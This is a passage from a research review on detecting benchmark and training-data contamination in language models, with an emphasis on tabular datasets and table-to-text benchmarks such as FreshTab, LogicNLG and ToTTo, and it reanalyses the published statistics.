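Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether models can reproduce datasets that people use to practise prediction. Iris lists the measurements of 150 flowers, Titanic lists the ship's passengers, and Adult contains US census records. Each usually exists as a CSV file, and a model that has memorised the file should be able to continue it. There are four tests:

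1. Header test: the model gets the first rows of the file and has to write the next ones.
2. Row completion: it gets several consecutive rows from a random place and has to write the next one.
3. Feature completion: it gets one row with a single value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and has to fill it in.
4. First token: it gets the same input as for row completion, but only the first token of its answer counts. Testers can compare its accuracy with always guessing the most common token.

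Nobody can work out the exact values in a random row, so a model that keeps getting them right must have seen them before.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the first rows of all six datasets that were freely available before 2021. GPT-4 could write out all of Iris and Wine. Neither model showed signs of having memorised rows from the middle of Adult or Housing, perhaps because programming tutorials often print only the first few rows of a file. The two models reproduced nothing from five datasets that weren't freely available before 2022. Except in the case of Iris, most of the open models had memorised only the first rows.

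Bordt and colleagues also checked whether this memory affects predictions. When they slightly changed the numbers or reworded the column names, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets and not at all on the new ones. The effect is even clearer with share prices. Given the last 20 values of the NASDAQ index, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, which was before its training cutoff. Nobody could have forecast that year's turbulent markets so accurately. For 2022 its error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% error from repeating the previous day's value.

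A positive result in a completion test is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but a negative result is only weak evidence against it, since the model may have stored rows that the prompt didn't bring out. Reproducing column names is weaker evidence than reproducing rows. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o was given a few rows of a heart-disease dataset and supplied column names such as "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG", spelled exactly as in the file. But GPT-4 could give the column names of FICO, a credit dataset that people have to register to download, without being able to reproduce any of its rows. It may have learned the names from documentation or research papers.

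### Multiple-choice questions about rows

In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran the same four tests on six open models and found almost no evidence of memorisation for two of the most famous datasets, Adult and Titanic. No model completed any of the 250 rows from Adult, and the best model completed 12 from Titanic. On Iris, the models completed between 1 and 182 rows. The tests have no threshold for how many correct rows indicate contamination, and Silvestri and colleagues conclude that completion tests are too coarse.

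Something probably went wrong with the first-token test. The model that got 182 Iris rows right scored 0 out of 250 on first tokens, yet a model that gets a whole row right must also get its first token right. The result for rows of Adult is less surprising than it seems, since even GPT-4 had shown no memory of rows from the middle of that file.

Their own method uses questions with five options:

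1. Choose rows with unusual combinations of values.
2. For a completion question, hide about 20% of the columns and offer five sets of values, one of them correct.
3. For an existence question, show five full rows, of which only one is in the dataset.
4. Ask the same questions about three altered versions of the dataset. One redraws each column at random, which breaks up the rows. Another swaps the values within each column. The third replaces the names of columns and categories with codes.
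5. Compare the model's accuracy with random guessing (20%) and with guesses based on how common each value is.

Silvestri and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated for a model if the model beats random guessing on the original version. Adult and Titanic meet this standard for all six models in the final comparison, a credit-card dataset for five, and Iris for four. Four other public datasets and an artificial one did not meet it for any model.

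A model can beat random guessing without having memorised the table, as one of the published Adult questions shows. It describes a married man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week and earns over $50,000. His age, occupation and capital loss are missing. In three of the options he is a farmer or fisher, in one he is an 82-year-old clerk, and in one he is a 39-year-old professional. A person who had never heard of the dataset would pick the professional, which is the correct answer.

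Results on the altered versions support the same conclusion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 72% of the Adult completion questions correctly on the original data, 57% on the version with broken-up rows, which has no original rows to remember, and 19% with coded names. None of the models did significantly better on Adult than guesses based on how common each value is. On the credit-card data, this Llama did better with coded names (68%) than with the real ones (39%), so it was probably using relationships between the numbers.

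The evidence of memorisation is stronger for Iris, because the four flagged models also beat the frequency-based guesses and did much worse on the altered versions. But in the published Iris question, only two of the five options are plausible sepal lengths for that species. A model that only knew the species' typical sepal lengths could get about half of such questions right, which is similar to the flagged models' scores of 40% to 53%.

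The method can also miss datasets that completion tests catch. Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B had memorised the first rows of Diabetes, but the multiple-choice questions flagged no model on that dataset. Silvestri and colleagues accept that their method cannot show that a dataset is clean. They suggest adding known data to a model's training set to measure how much the method misses.

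### Comparing probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and training on a text raises that probability. A high probability alone is only weak evidence of memorisation, because simple or repetitive text also scores highly. Testers therefore need a baseline for comparison.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare a benchmark with itself in a different order. The order of examples in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that clearly prefers the published order has probably trained on the published file. The testers divide the file into blocks, often 50, and calculate for each block

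*s* = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders)

A standard statistical test then checks whether the average of *s* is above zero. If the order is arbitrary, the rate of false alarms is known in advance.

Oren and colleagues checked the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten benchmarks added. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, about four copies were enough for fairly reliable detection. The researchers also tested four existing open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination.

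The test detects only memorisation of the benchmark file. A model could have memorised every Wikipedia page behind ToTTo and still assign no higher probability to ToTTo's order than to a shuffled one. LogicNLG raises another problem because it has five sentences for each table. If sentences about the same table are adjacent in the file, any model will assign that order a higher probability, because the same names recur. A tester would have to keep each table's sentences together and shuffle only the tables.

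Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, change what comes before an example. Their method, CoDeC, works like this:

1. Measure the average log probability of the tokens in an example.
2. Put another example from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for many examples, and report the percentage for which the probability fell.

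The extra example usually raises the probability if the dataset is new to the model, because it provides information about the kind of text to predict. It adds little information when the model has already memorised the dataset, and may even interfere with recall.

CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly when tested on models with public training data. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same data. Even a very high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. A model trained on some questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, also got high scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. A high score on LogicNLG might likewise mean that a model had trained on similar sentences from TabFact.

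Low scores can mislead too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Falcon3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 78.1%, and Pythia, whose training data is older than the benchmark, scored 1.3%. When the paper kept the problems but redefined plus, minus, times and divide, the score fell to 0% for all five models. The models can't have forgotten the problems, and the fall probably happened because the new definitions made the examples look so alike that each one helped with the next.

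Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels and changed spacing lower the score even for training data. Tables can be written in many formats, so a model that learned a table as HTML might look uncontaminated when the tester uses Markdown. Both probability methods also need the model's probabilities for a given text, which many companies don't provide.

### Searching the training data

*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers trained further on about 4 million tables. The model predicts a missing value in a row, such as a category or a price range. Because its training data is public, Gorla and Puduppully could look for contamination directly.

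A search of the training data for the ten test datasets on which Tabula-8B was most accurate found some form of contamination in eight. One was about women's employment, and all 753 of its test rows were in the training data, with the answers. Some column names were slightly different ("k618" instead of "kids618"), which can be enough to make a program that removes duplicates miss the copy. For a Bitcoin dataset, individual test records appeared in up to four places, each time with the closing price that the model was supposed to predict.

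The most relevant case for table descriptions is a dataset of Peloton workouts, where Tabula-8B has to give the day of the week for a date. None of the workouts turned up in the training data, but a search for records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" found 844, in unrelated tables such as a list of transit delays in Toronto. Tabula-8B could have learned the answer without seeing the test table, and neither a completion test nor a shuffled-order test would reveal this.

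Finding an answer in the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised it, so Gorla and Puduppully also compared Tabula-8B with a control. The control was the same base model, trained on general instructions and the answer format but not on the tables. Tabula-8B was 17.9 percentage points more accurate on 12 datasets of share prices and other financial data, which are widely copied online, but had no advantage on 14 other datasets. This pattern would be expected if its advantage came from memorisation.

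The search covered only the most successful datasets because the whole collection was too large, so eight out of ten is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Memorisation doesn't explain all of the high scores. The control also did well on the financial data, where the input often includes an adjusted closing price almost identical to the answer.

### Changing the test items

If nobody can search the training data, testers can change the test items and see whether scores fall. Wang (2026), in *GLEAN*, combines several such checks, including rewording questions, renaming columns, changing their order and swapping values. He applied them to TAPAS and TAPEX, here in versions that answer questions about tables. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the expected one on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, the results were:

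| Change | TAPEX | TAPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.290 |
| Values swapped | 0.349 | 0.211 |
| Effect of rewording by GPT-5.2 | +0.001 | −0.003 |

The fall in scores after values are swapped is not evidence of memorisation, because answers are still marked against the original ones. People checked a sample of the changed items and found that the original answer was rarely still correct. If a question about Aldermouth's titles becomes one about Brackwater's, the correct answer changes from five to four, but a model that reads the table correctly and answers four gets no credit. A model that ignored the change and repeated a memorised answer of five would keep its score. Wang therefore treats the swaps as stress tests.

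The rewording results show no sign that either model depended on the exact wording of these questions. On TableBench, a harder set, however, rewording cut TAPEX's score from 0.137 to 0.010. With a starting score that low, the model may simply have been bad at handling unfamiliar wording.

*The Mighty ToRR* (2025) reduces the influence of memory by presenting every example in 35 different ways. A model that can answer only the one version it has memorised scores 2.8% on that example. This limits the benefit of memorising an exact string, but a model that has learned who won a cup can give the answer in any format, so *The Mighty ToRR* doesn't rule out contamination.

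### When contamination leaves no clear trace

All of these tests can miss contamination, and current training methods make some of them less reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated two small models by training them on half the questions from several maths and science benchmarks, along with worked solutions. They used the other half for comparison. The contamination raised one model's average accuracy by about 9 points more than training on clean data did.

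They then tried ten detection methods. Some worked fairly well at first, and the best separated questions used in training from the others with a score of 89%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, weakened detection. The model became more confident in all its answers, and the difference in probability between familiar and unfamiliar questions shrank. More reinforcement learning weakened detection further, but the model's accuracy remained well above that of models trained on clean data.

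In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues contaminated models that had already learned to reason. Most detection methods then did little better than chance, partly because the models also became more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not include tables. But developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning, usually far more than these experiments used, so a test that finds no memorisation in such a model is weak evidence that there is none.

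### From memorised data to table descriptions

None of the results above come from LogicNLG, ToTTo or WebNLG, but the tests would be fairly easy to adapt to them. For ToTTo, a tester could give a model the start of a sentence and see how it continues. If the model completes the sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker with the under-23 title, which annotators deleted, it has probably learned the Wikipedia version. If it reproduces the exact wording of many revised sentences, it has probably learned the benchmark. To test whether the model has memorised the facts, the tester could ask about Becker's competitions without showing the table.

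Facts are probably the most likely of the three to be in a model's memory. The Iris and Titanic datasets appear in many tutorials, while a Wikipedia table about one season of a minor league may exist in only a few copies. But the names of the winners may also appear in news reports, club histories and other tables. Completion tests and shuffled-order tests can't detect whether a model knows such facts, so a benchmark could pass both and still contain many statements that a model could write from memory.

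Memory should also matter less for descriptions than for predictions. When a model predicts tomorrow's share price, the answer isn't in the prompt, so a memorised price is very useful. When it describes a table, nearly everything it needs is in the prompt, so it may not use its memory even if it has memorised the table. Testing this requires tables that are too new for the model to have memorised or that contradict what it has memorised.

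## Comparisons of older tables with tables newer than the training data

If models rely on memory to describe tables, they should make more mistakes on tables that they can't have memorised. The most thorough test of this prediction is FreshTab, which Onderková and colleagues presented in October 2025. They conclude that models do clearly worse on new tables when scored by automatic metrics, but not when scored by human annotators or an LLM judge. But their published figures suggest that one of the two automatic metrics shows no effect of age when the old and new tests ask for the same kinds of statement.

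### How FreshTab finds new tables

Wikipedia has about 64 million pages, so nobody can check them all for new tables. FreshTab starts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts, and works in five steps:

1. Query Wikidata for hand-picked types of subject whose pages tend to contain tables, such as elections and sports competitions. Keep a page if its event took place after a chosen date, or if someone first created the page after that date.
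2. Download the pages and pick one table from each, skipping tables that are too small or mostly empty, as tables about future events often are.
3. Clean the tables by shortening long ones, simplifying headings that span several columns, and deleting references, very long entries and empty rows.
4. Select pages to get the desired mix of four domains: sport, politics, culture and other.
5. Draw five of the nine kinds of statement at random for each table.

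The check on the creation date excludes old pages with recent updates. If the invented Lowland Cup had a page listing all its winners, an editor might add a row for 2025, but a model could still have memorised every other row.

For February to May 2025, the search found 531 English pages with new tables, including 204 about sport and 142 about politics. Other languages had fewer, with 187 pages in German and 54 in Swedish. Only one of the Swedish pages was about politics.

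### Three sets of tables and six models

Onderková and colleagues compared three sets of English tables:

- Old tables: 100 from LoTNLG, whose tables come from the 2020 dataset LogicNLG. Of these, 73 are about sport, 11 about culture, 3 about politics and 13 about other subjects.
- Matched new tables: 100 from February to May 2025, with the same mix of domains.
- Balanced new tables: 200 from the same months, spread evenly across the four domains.

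Age could explain a difference between the old and the matched tables. The two new sets differ in domain rather than age, so a difference between them shows the effect of the domains.

All six models were open: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3, and two reasoning models, Magistral and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. Each model wrote five statements per table, in two setups. In one, the prompt specified a kind of statement, such as a count or a superlative, and the model wrote one statement at a time. In the other, the prompt described all nine kinds, and the model wrote five statements of its choice at once. Both prompts included an instruction to give the reasoning first.

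For the human evaluation, crowdworkers read statements by Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen about 50 tables from each set. Each model wrote five statements per table, for a total of 1,000 statements per set. Each worker received three tables with 21 statements each. One of the 21 was about a different table, to check that the worker was paying attention.

### The scores side by side

The first four rows of this table give the percentage of statements that the entailment models TAPEX and TAPAS accepted, averaged across the six models. The last two rows give the number of error marks the annotators made.

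| Measure | Old tables | Matched new tables | Balanced new tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX, prescribed kinds | 82.4% | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| TAPAS, prescribed kinds | 84.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| TAPEX, free choice | 83.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| TAPAS, free choice | 83.9% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| "Incorrect" marks per 1,000 statements | 300 | 226 | 269 |
| All error marks per 1,000 statements | 539 | 444 | 480 |

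When the kinds are prescribed, TAPAS scores fall by between 3 and 12 points on the matched new tables for five of the six models, and TAPEX scores fall slightly for all six. When the models choose the kinds themselves, neither score falls on those tables. The annotators found fewer errors on the matched new tables than on the old ones for every model they checked.

The LLM judge, Llama 3.3, often gave prescribed statements higher scores on the matched tables and lower scores on the balanced ones, but few of the differences were statistically significant. The judge deserves the most weight of the three automatic measures because its scores matched the annotators' judgments far better than those of TAPAS or TAPEX. TAPEX's scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the annotators' judgments, which means they account for about 1% of the variation in those judgments.

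### Which differences are larger than chance

Onderková and colleagues write that the fall in TAPEX scores on FreshTab is statistically significant for most models when the prompt prescribes the kind of statement, but this is true only of the balanced tables. The next table gives each model's TAPEX score with prescribed kinds of statement and the *p*-value for the comparison with the old tables. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

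| Model | Old | Matched new | *p* | Balanced new | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 83.4% | 82.4% | 0.67 | 77.7% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 | 84.4% | 83.2% | 0.61 | 80.7% | 0.08 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 79.0% | 78.4% | 0.82 | 75.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 81.0% | 79.8% | 0.63 | 75.0% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek | 84.6% | 80.8% | 0.11 | 75.2% | below 0.01 |
| Magistral | 81.8% | 81.0% | 0.75 | 76.3% | 0.02 |

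No model's score falls significantly on the matched tables, and these are the only tables that isolate age from domain. With 500 statements per set and scores around 82%, chance alone produces differences of up to about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 500) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

in 95% of comparisons. Even if all six models are pooled, the average fall of 1.4 points isn't significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

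The largest falls in TAPAS scores, however, 12.4 points for Gemma and 10.4 for Llama, are far too big to be due to chance, so something about the matched tables or the prompts lowered TAPAS's acceptance rate.

Mistral's row for the matched tables is identical in the results for both setups, even in the average length of the statements, so one of the two is probably a copying error. A separate breakdown by kind of statement implies that TAPEX accepted 84.4% of Mistral's prescribed statements on the old tables and 79.0% on the matched ones. The summary gives 79.0% for the *old* tables, so it may have a row in the wrong place. If the breakdown is right, Mistral's score fell by 5.4 points, which would be significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.03). With six models, though, chance produces at least one result that strong about 15% of the time. The breakdown also differs from the summary on Gemma, showing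 a slightly higher score on the new tables. Correcting both models' scores hardly changes the average, which then falls by 1.8 points instead of 1.4.

### Different kinds of statement

The two benchmarks prescribe different mixes of statement kinds. LoTNLG takes its kinds from sentences that people had written about the same tables, and people mostly write comparisons, counts and superlatives. FreshTab has no human-written sentences, so it draws the kinds at random. As a result, statements about all rows and negative statements make up 7% of the prescribed statements for the old tables but 21% for the matched new ones.

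TAPEX accepts statements about all rows and negative statements least often. On the matched tables, depending on the model, it accepted 44% to 75% of the statements about all rows and 54% to 66% of the negative ones, compared with 84% to 97% of the rankings. A random draw can also assign a kind of statement that doesn't suit the table. If the rows have nothing in common, for example, it is hard to write anything true and sensible about all of them.

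The breakdown makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose that each kind of statement counted as much on the new tables as it does on the old ones. The average TAPEX score would then be:

| | Old tables | Matched new tables | Balanced new tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 82.4% | 80.9% | 76.8% |
| With the old mix of kinds | 82.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |

The old tables score 82.8% in the second row because of the discrepancies for Mistral and Gemma. The fall on the matched tables disappears, but about half of the fall on the balanced tables remains.

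There is no such breakdown for TAPAS, but the free-choice results point to the same conclusion. When the models choose what to write about instead of having it set by random draws, the average TAPAS score is 83.9% on the old tables and 84.2% on the matched ones. If TAPAS or the models simply did worse on unfamiliar tables, the scores should have fallen in both setups.

### Sport and other domains

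The remaining fall on the balanced tables suggests that sport is easier than the other domains. TAPEX's scores by domain are consistent with this. With prescribed kinds, every model scored significantly higher on sport than on the lowest-scoring domain.

The human annotators found the opposite. On the balanced tables, they made about 44 "incorrect" or "misleading" marks per 100 statements about sport, 36 about other subjects, 32 about politics and 26 about culture. Each domain had only 11 to 15 tables, so the exact order may be due to chance, but the marks give no sign that sport is easy.

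TAPEX may just be better at judging statements about sport. It was trained on TabFact, the source of LogicNLG's tables, and nearly three quarters of the old tables in this comparison are about sport. A metric trained on few tables about elections and film awards could well reject more true statements about them. This would explain why TAPEX and TAPAS reject more statements about the balanced tables than about the old ones, even though people marked fewer errors on the balanced tables. Comparing TAPEX's judgments with the human ones, separately for each domain and each set, would test this directly.

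### Why people marked fewer errors on new tables

Nobody would expect new tables to make a model more accurate, so the fall from 300 to 226 "incorrect" marks needs an explanation.

Onderková and colleagues attribute this result partly to simpler statements about the new tables. On the old tables, models wrote sentences such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", which requires checking a column and counting. On the new ones, they more often wrote sentences such as "France is in qualifying group D". The researchers think that the models reused patterns from training when describing the old tables and made safer claims about the new ones.

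If models attempt less when they describe newer tables, they may make fewer mistakes for that reason alone, and the error counts understate the effect of age. To rule this out, annotators would have to judge statements of the same kind about older and newer tables.

Errors on the old tables often concerned exact values, but on the new tables, models also misunderstood what the table was about. One table listed the awards won by the film *Bird*, and a model concluded that *Bird* had won more awards than any other film at the Sudbury Film Festival, although the table included no other films. Models also confused rows with columns and misread column labels, tables within tables and unusual formats, such as a speech transcript. A model might understand a table's layout better if it saw the table in training, even if it can't recall the values. But the new tables may simply have more unusual layouts.

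Chance probably plays some part as well. Each set's 1,000 statements describe only 50 tables, 20 per table, so one confusing table can produce many errors. For sports tables, annotators made about 40 "incorrect" or "misleading" marks per 100 statements on the old tables, 33 on the new tables in the matched set and 44 on those in the balanced set. The two groups of new sports tables differ more from each other than either does from the old ones, even though they were collected in the same way from the same months.

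The number of "not checkable" labels is better evidence about memory than the total. If models added remembered facts to their descriptions, they should do so mainly for old tables, and annotators would label those additions "not checkable". Annotators used this label 69 times for the old tables, 71 times for the matched ones and 55 times for the balanced ones. So there is no sign that models added facts from memory to descriptions of old tables, at least when they wrote single statements. Models have more room for such additions when they write whole paragraphs, as in Kasner and Dušek's study.

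### How new the new tables are

Any old material among the new tables would make the two sets more alike and hide an effect of age. Onderková and colleagues found only one translated page but didn't search for others systematically. A newly created page about an old event would cause the same problem, since models could know the facts from other sources. Pages about events after the cutoff date are less likely to have this problem.

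A model may have seen data newer than its stated training cutoff, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a physics olympiad held in July 2025, after the model's stated cutoff of January 2025 but before its release in February 2026. The stated cutoff usually refers to the text used in the first stage of training, and developers may use newer material in later stages. Only tests published after a model's release are therefore certain to be new to it. By this standard, FreshTab's tables from February to May 2025 aren't certain to be new to Magistral, which came out in June 2025, and some aren't certain to be new to Gemma 3, which came out in March.

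Choosing one date for all models causes bigger problems. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tests models on data-science programming tasks and divides the tasks at June 2024. Pass rates were 3.5% lower on average for the newer tasks, but there were only 96 of these, against 904 older ones. Results also varied by model: GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. These models came out in 2026, and their training data almost certainly includes text from after June 2024, so they may have been trained on tasks from both groups. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, avoids this problem by applying a separate date to each model. It excludes a question only for models whose cutoff falls after the question's estimated start.

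### What new tables can and cannot test

FreshTab uses tables about new events, which a model has no memory of, so it can show whether memory helps with old tables. Testing whether memory interferes when a table contradicts it requires tables with altered facts, because a model could do equally well on old and new tables and still replace an altered date with the real one.

An obscure subject has much the same effect as a new one. In an experiment with data from a portal for mathematical research, one record contained only a first name (David), the occupation "researcher" and the name of an engineering school in Strasbourg. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 wrote a full paragraph about David's successful career and the respect of his peers. No model could have known which David this was, so these additions came from the usual pattern of a biography, not from memory of a person. When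 the prompt included examples, one of which had missing information, Llama 3 wrote a single sentence that kept to the record. This suggests that well-chosen examples can prevent unsupported additions rather than cause them.

### Biographies created after June 2024

The experiment with David comes from a study that also compared old and new data. Iravani and Conrad (2024), in *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation*, had models write biographies from the fact boxes in WikiBio and from those on Wikipedia pages created after June 2024. They used Llama 3 70B, which Meta had released in April 2024, and Phi-3 14B, which Microsoft had released in May. The new pages therefore meet the stricter standard of being newer than the release of both models. (Iravani and Conrad add a caveat: the models might have written some of the new pages themselves.)

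They scored the biographies by comparing them with the Wikipedia text, using BLEU and a second metric, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words:

| Model and prompt | BLEU, WikiBio | BLEU, new pages | BERTScore, WikiBio | BERTScore, new pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no examples | 0.401 | 0.417 | 0.573 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3, one example | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3, several examples | 0.422 | 0.489 | 0.606 | 0.577 |
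| Phi-3, no examples | 0.470 | 0.405 | 0.571 | 0.549 |
| Phi-3, one example | 0.407 | 0.425 | 0.587 | 0.556 |
| Phi-3, several examples | 0.356 | 0.410 | 0.566 | 0.554 |

BERTScore is lower on the new pages than on the older ones in all six comparisons, but BLEU is higher in five of them.

Iravani and Conrad mainly studied whether examples in the prompt help. They report that examples improved the biographies more on the new pages than on WikiBio, and suggest that the models needed examples less for WikiBio because they had already learned the material in training. For Llama 3, examples raise BLEU by 0.072 on the new pages and 0.021 on WikiBio. But they raise BERTScore by almost the same amount on both, 0.035 and 0.033, so the finding depends on the measure used.

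The set of new pages also seems to have been very small. Llama 3 rated the biographies as well, and some of its average ratings on the new pages, such as 2.875 and 4.938, are consistent with whole-number ratings of 16 texts, while others fit 17 or 18. With so few biographies, a difference of 0.03 or even 0.07 means little.

Neither measure compares the text with the fact box, so a model that hallucinated by adding a remembered detail from the article would score higher. If memory does explain the lower BERTScore values on the new pages, they may show only that models couldn't recall the wording of new articles. Iravani and Conrad checked for hallucinations by hand, but in only ten texts per dataset.

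### Reading compared with recall

Age has a much larger effect in tests where the model has to supply the facts itself. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds questions from facts added to Wikidata during two periods, one in 2021 and one in 2025. When the smaller models were not given a table or text containing the answer, they did sharply worse on the 2025 questions.

Accuracy did not fall on newer material in a test where the prompt contained that material. In *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered multiple-choice questions about complete online discussions. Their average accuracy was 43.6% on discussions from 2008 to 2018 and 44.9% on discussions from early 2026. The strongest group of models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, scored 51.1% and 53.0%. But the old discussions all came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference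 between the two sites could have offset a benefit from memory of the older discussions.

Testing models without the table shows how well they can answer from memory. In *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024), models answered 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from ToTTo and HiTab, once with the table and once without. Without it, all of them did little better than random guessing, even though the ToTTo tables come from Wikipedia. The models could therefore recall very little of the information they needed. Today's larger models may recall more, and even a memory too incomplete to answer a question could help a model read the table correctly.

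A test that withholds the table should include new tables as well as old ones, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. For *LiveXiv*, Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write questions about figures and tables in newly posted research papers. They then gave the questions to Llama 3.1 70B without the images, several times to rule out lucky guesses. The model consistently answered about 30% of the questions correctly, and they removed those questions. Since the papers were new, most of these answers must have come from clues in the questions or from general knowledge. A score on old tables is therefore evidence of memory only if it is higher than the score on new ones.

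### A missing drop is weak evidence too

Researchers often treat a drop in scores on tables from after the training cutoff as a sign of contamination, and the lack of a drop as reassuring. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether scores drop can depend on how the questions are written.

Researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had a language model turn their theorems into 1,643 questions that take several steps to answer. Eight models, two from each of four families, scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and had three models fill them in. On this task, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff. With an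 earlier collection of papers and older models, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Material from Wikipedia behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from its pages on current events, then had a language model reword each question while keeping the answers. The next table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
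| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

The facts were the same in both versions, so rewording can hide a drop without removing the contamination. To confirm this, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish that data. They used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for fill-in questions, but in only 17.5% for questions written by a language model.

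Describing a table falls between the two types of question. Apart from FreshTab's cleaning, the cells in the prompt match those on Wikipedia, so the model might recall them. But the model writes its own sentences about the cells, and many of these require a count or comparison that may not appear in the training data. FreshTab's result could therefore mean either that the models did not memorise the old tables or that they memorised them but did not benefit.

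### Models with different cutoffs on the same tables

All of these comparisons are limited because old and new tables differ in more than age and can't be matched on everything. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes the same problem in its own data. GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 74.4% on periods that its training data could have covered and 72.8% on later ones, with an uncertainty interval for the difference of −5.3 to +8.5 points. The paper argues that even a precise estimate wouldn't bound the effect of contamination, because the topics may also differ in difficulty.

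One response is to compare only items of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, divides its 40 tasks into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on easy tasks from after it. The corresponding scores were 38.6 and 31.7 for medium tasks, and 18.2 and 22.5 for hard ones. GPT-5 did not score consistently higher on older tasks, but each group contains only a handful of tasks.

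A better design gives the *same* tables to models with different cutoffs. A table's difficulty then stays the same, and only its place in the models' memory changes. The statistics come from educational testing, where the Rasch model separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Shabtay and colleagues use it to compare models across successive versions of their benchmark. If θ is a model's skill and β is a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

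1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Memory can enter as an extra term *m*, which applies only if the table is older than the model's cutoff:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β + *m*))

With one model, *m* and β can't be told apart, because a lower score on new tables could mean either that they are harder or that the model doesn't remember them. With two models, they can. Take these invented scores:

| Tables | Earlier model, cutoff in 2023 | Later model, cutoff in early 2026 |
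|---|---|---|
| From before 2020 | 80% (may remember) | 86% (may remember) |
| February to May 2025 | 74% (cannot remember) | 84% (may remember) |
| Autumn 2026 | 76% (cannot remember) | 82% (cannot remember) |

The earlier model scores 6 points lower on the 2025 tables than on the old ones, and the later model scores 2 points lower. Both groups of tables predate the later model's cutoff, so its drop reflects only the difference in difficulty. The earlier model's additional 4-point drop is the effect of memorization. The later model's greater skill doesn't distort this result, because it raises that model's scores on both groups. The tables from autumn 2026 provide a check. Neither model saw them in training, so both models should score lower on them than on the old tables by about the same amount, as they do here.

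The subtraction is only approximate with percentages, because a model close to 100% has little room to improve. The Rasch formula corrects part of this problem. Choosing two models of similar skill, ideally from the same family, also reduces the risk that one of them is especially good at a certain type of table.

Nobody appears to have done this for table descriptions. The nearest studies concern other tasks:

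- *UnSeenTimeQA* (2024) gave questions about 2023 to two versions of GPT-4, one with knowledge up to September 2021 and one up to December 2023. The later version's accuracy was 100% to 177% higher. These questions required recall, and the later version may also have been better in general. Questions about earlier years, which both versions could know, would show how much better.
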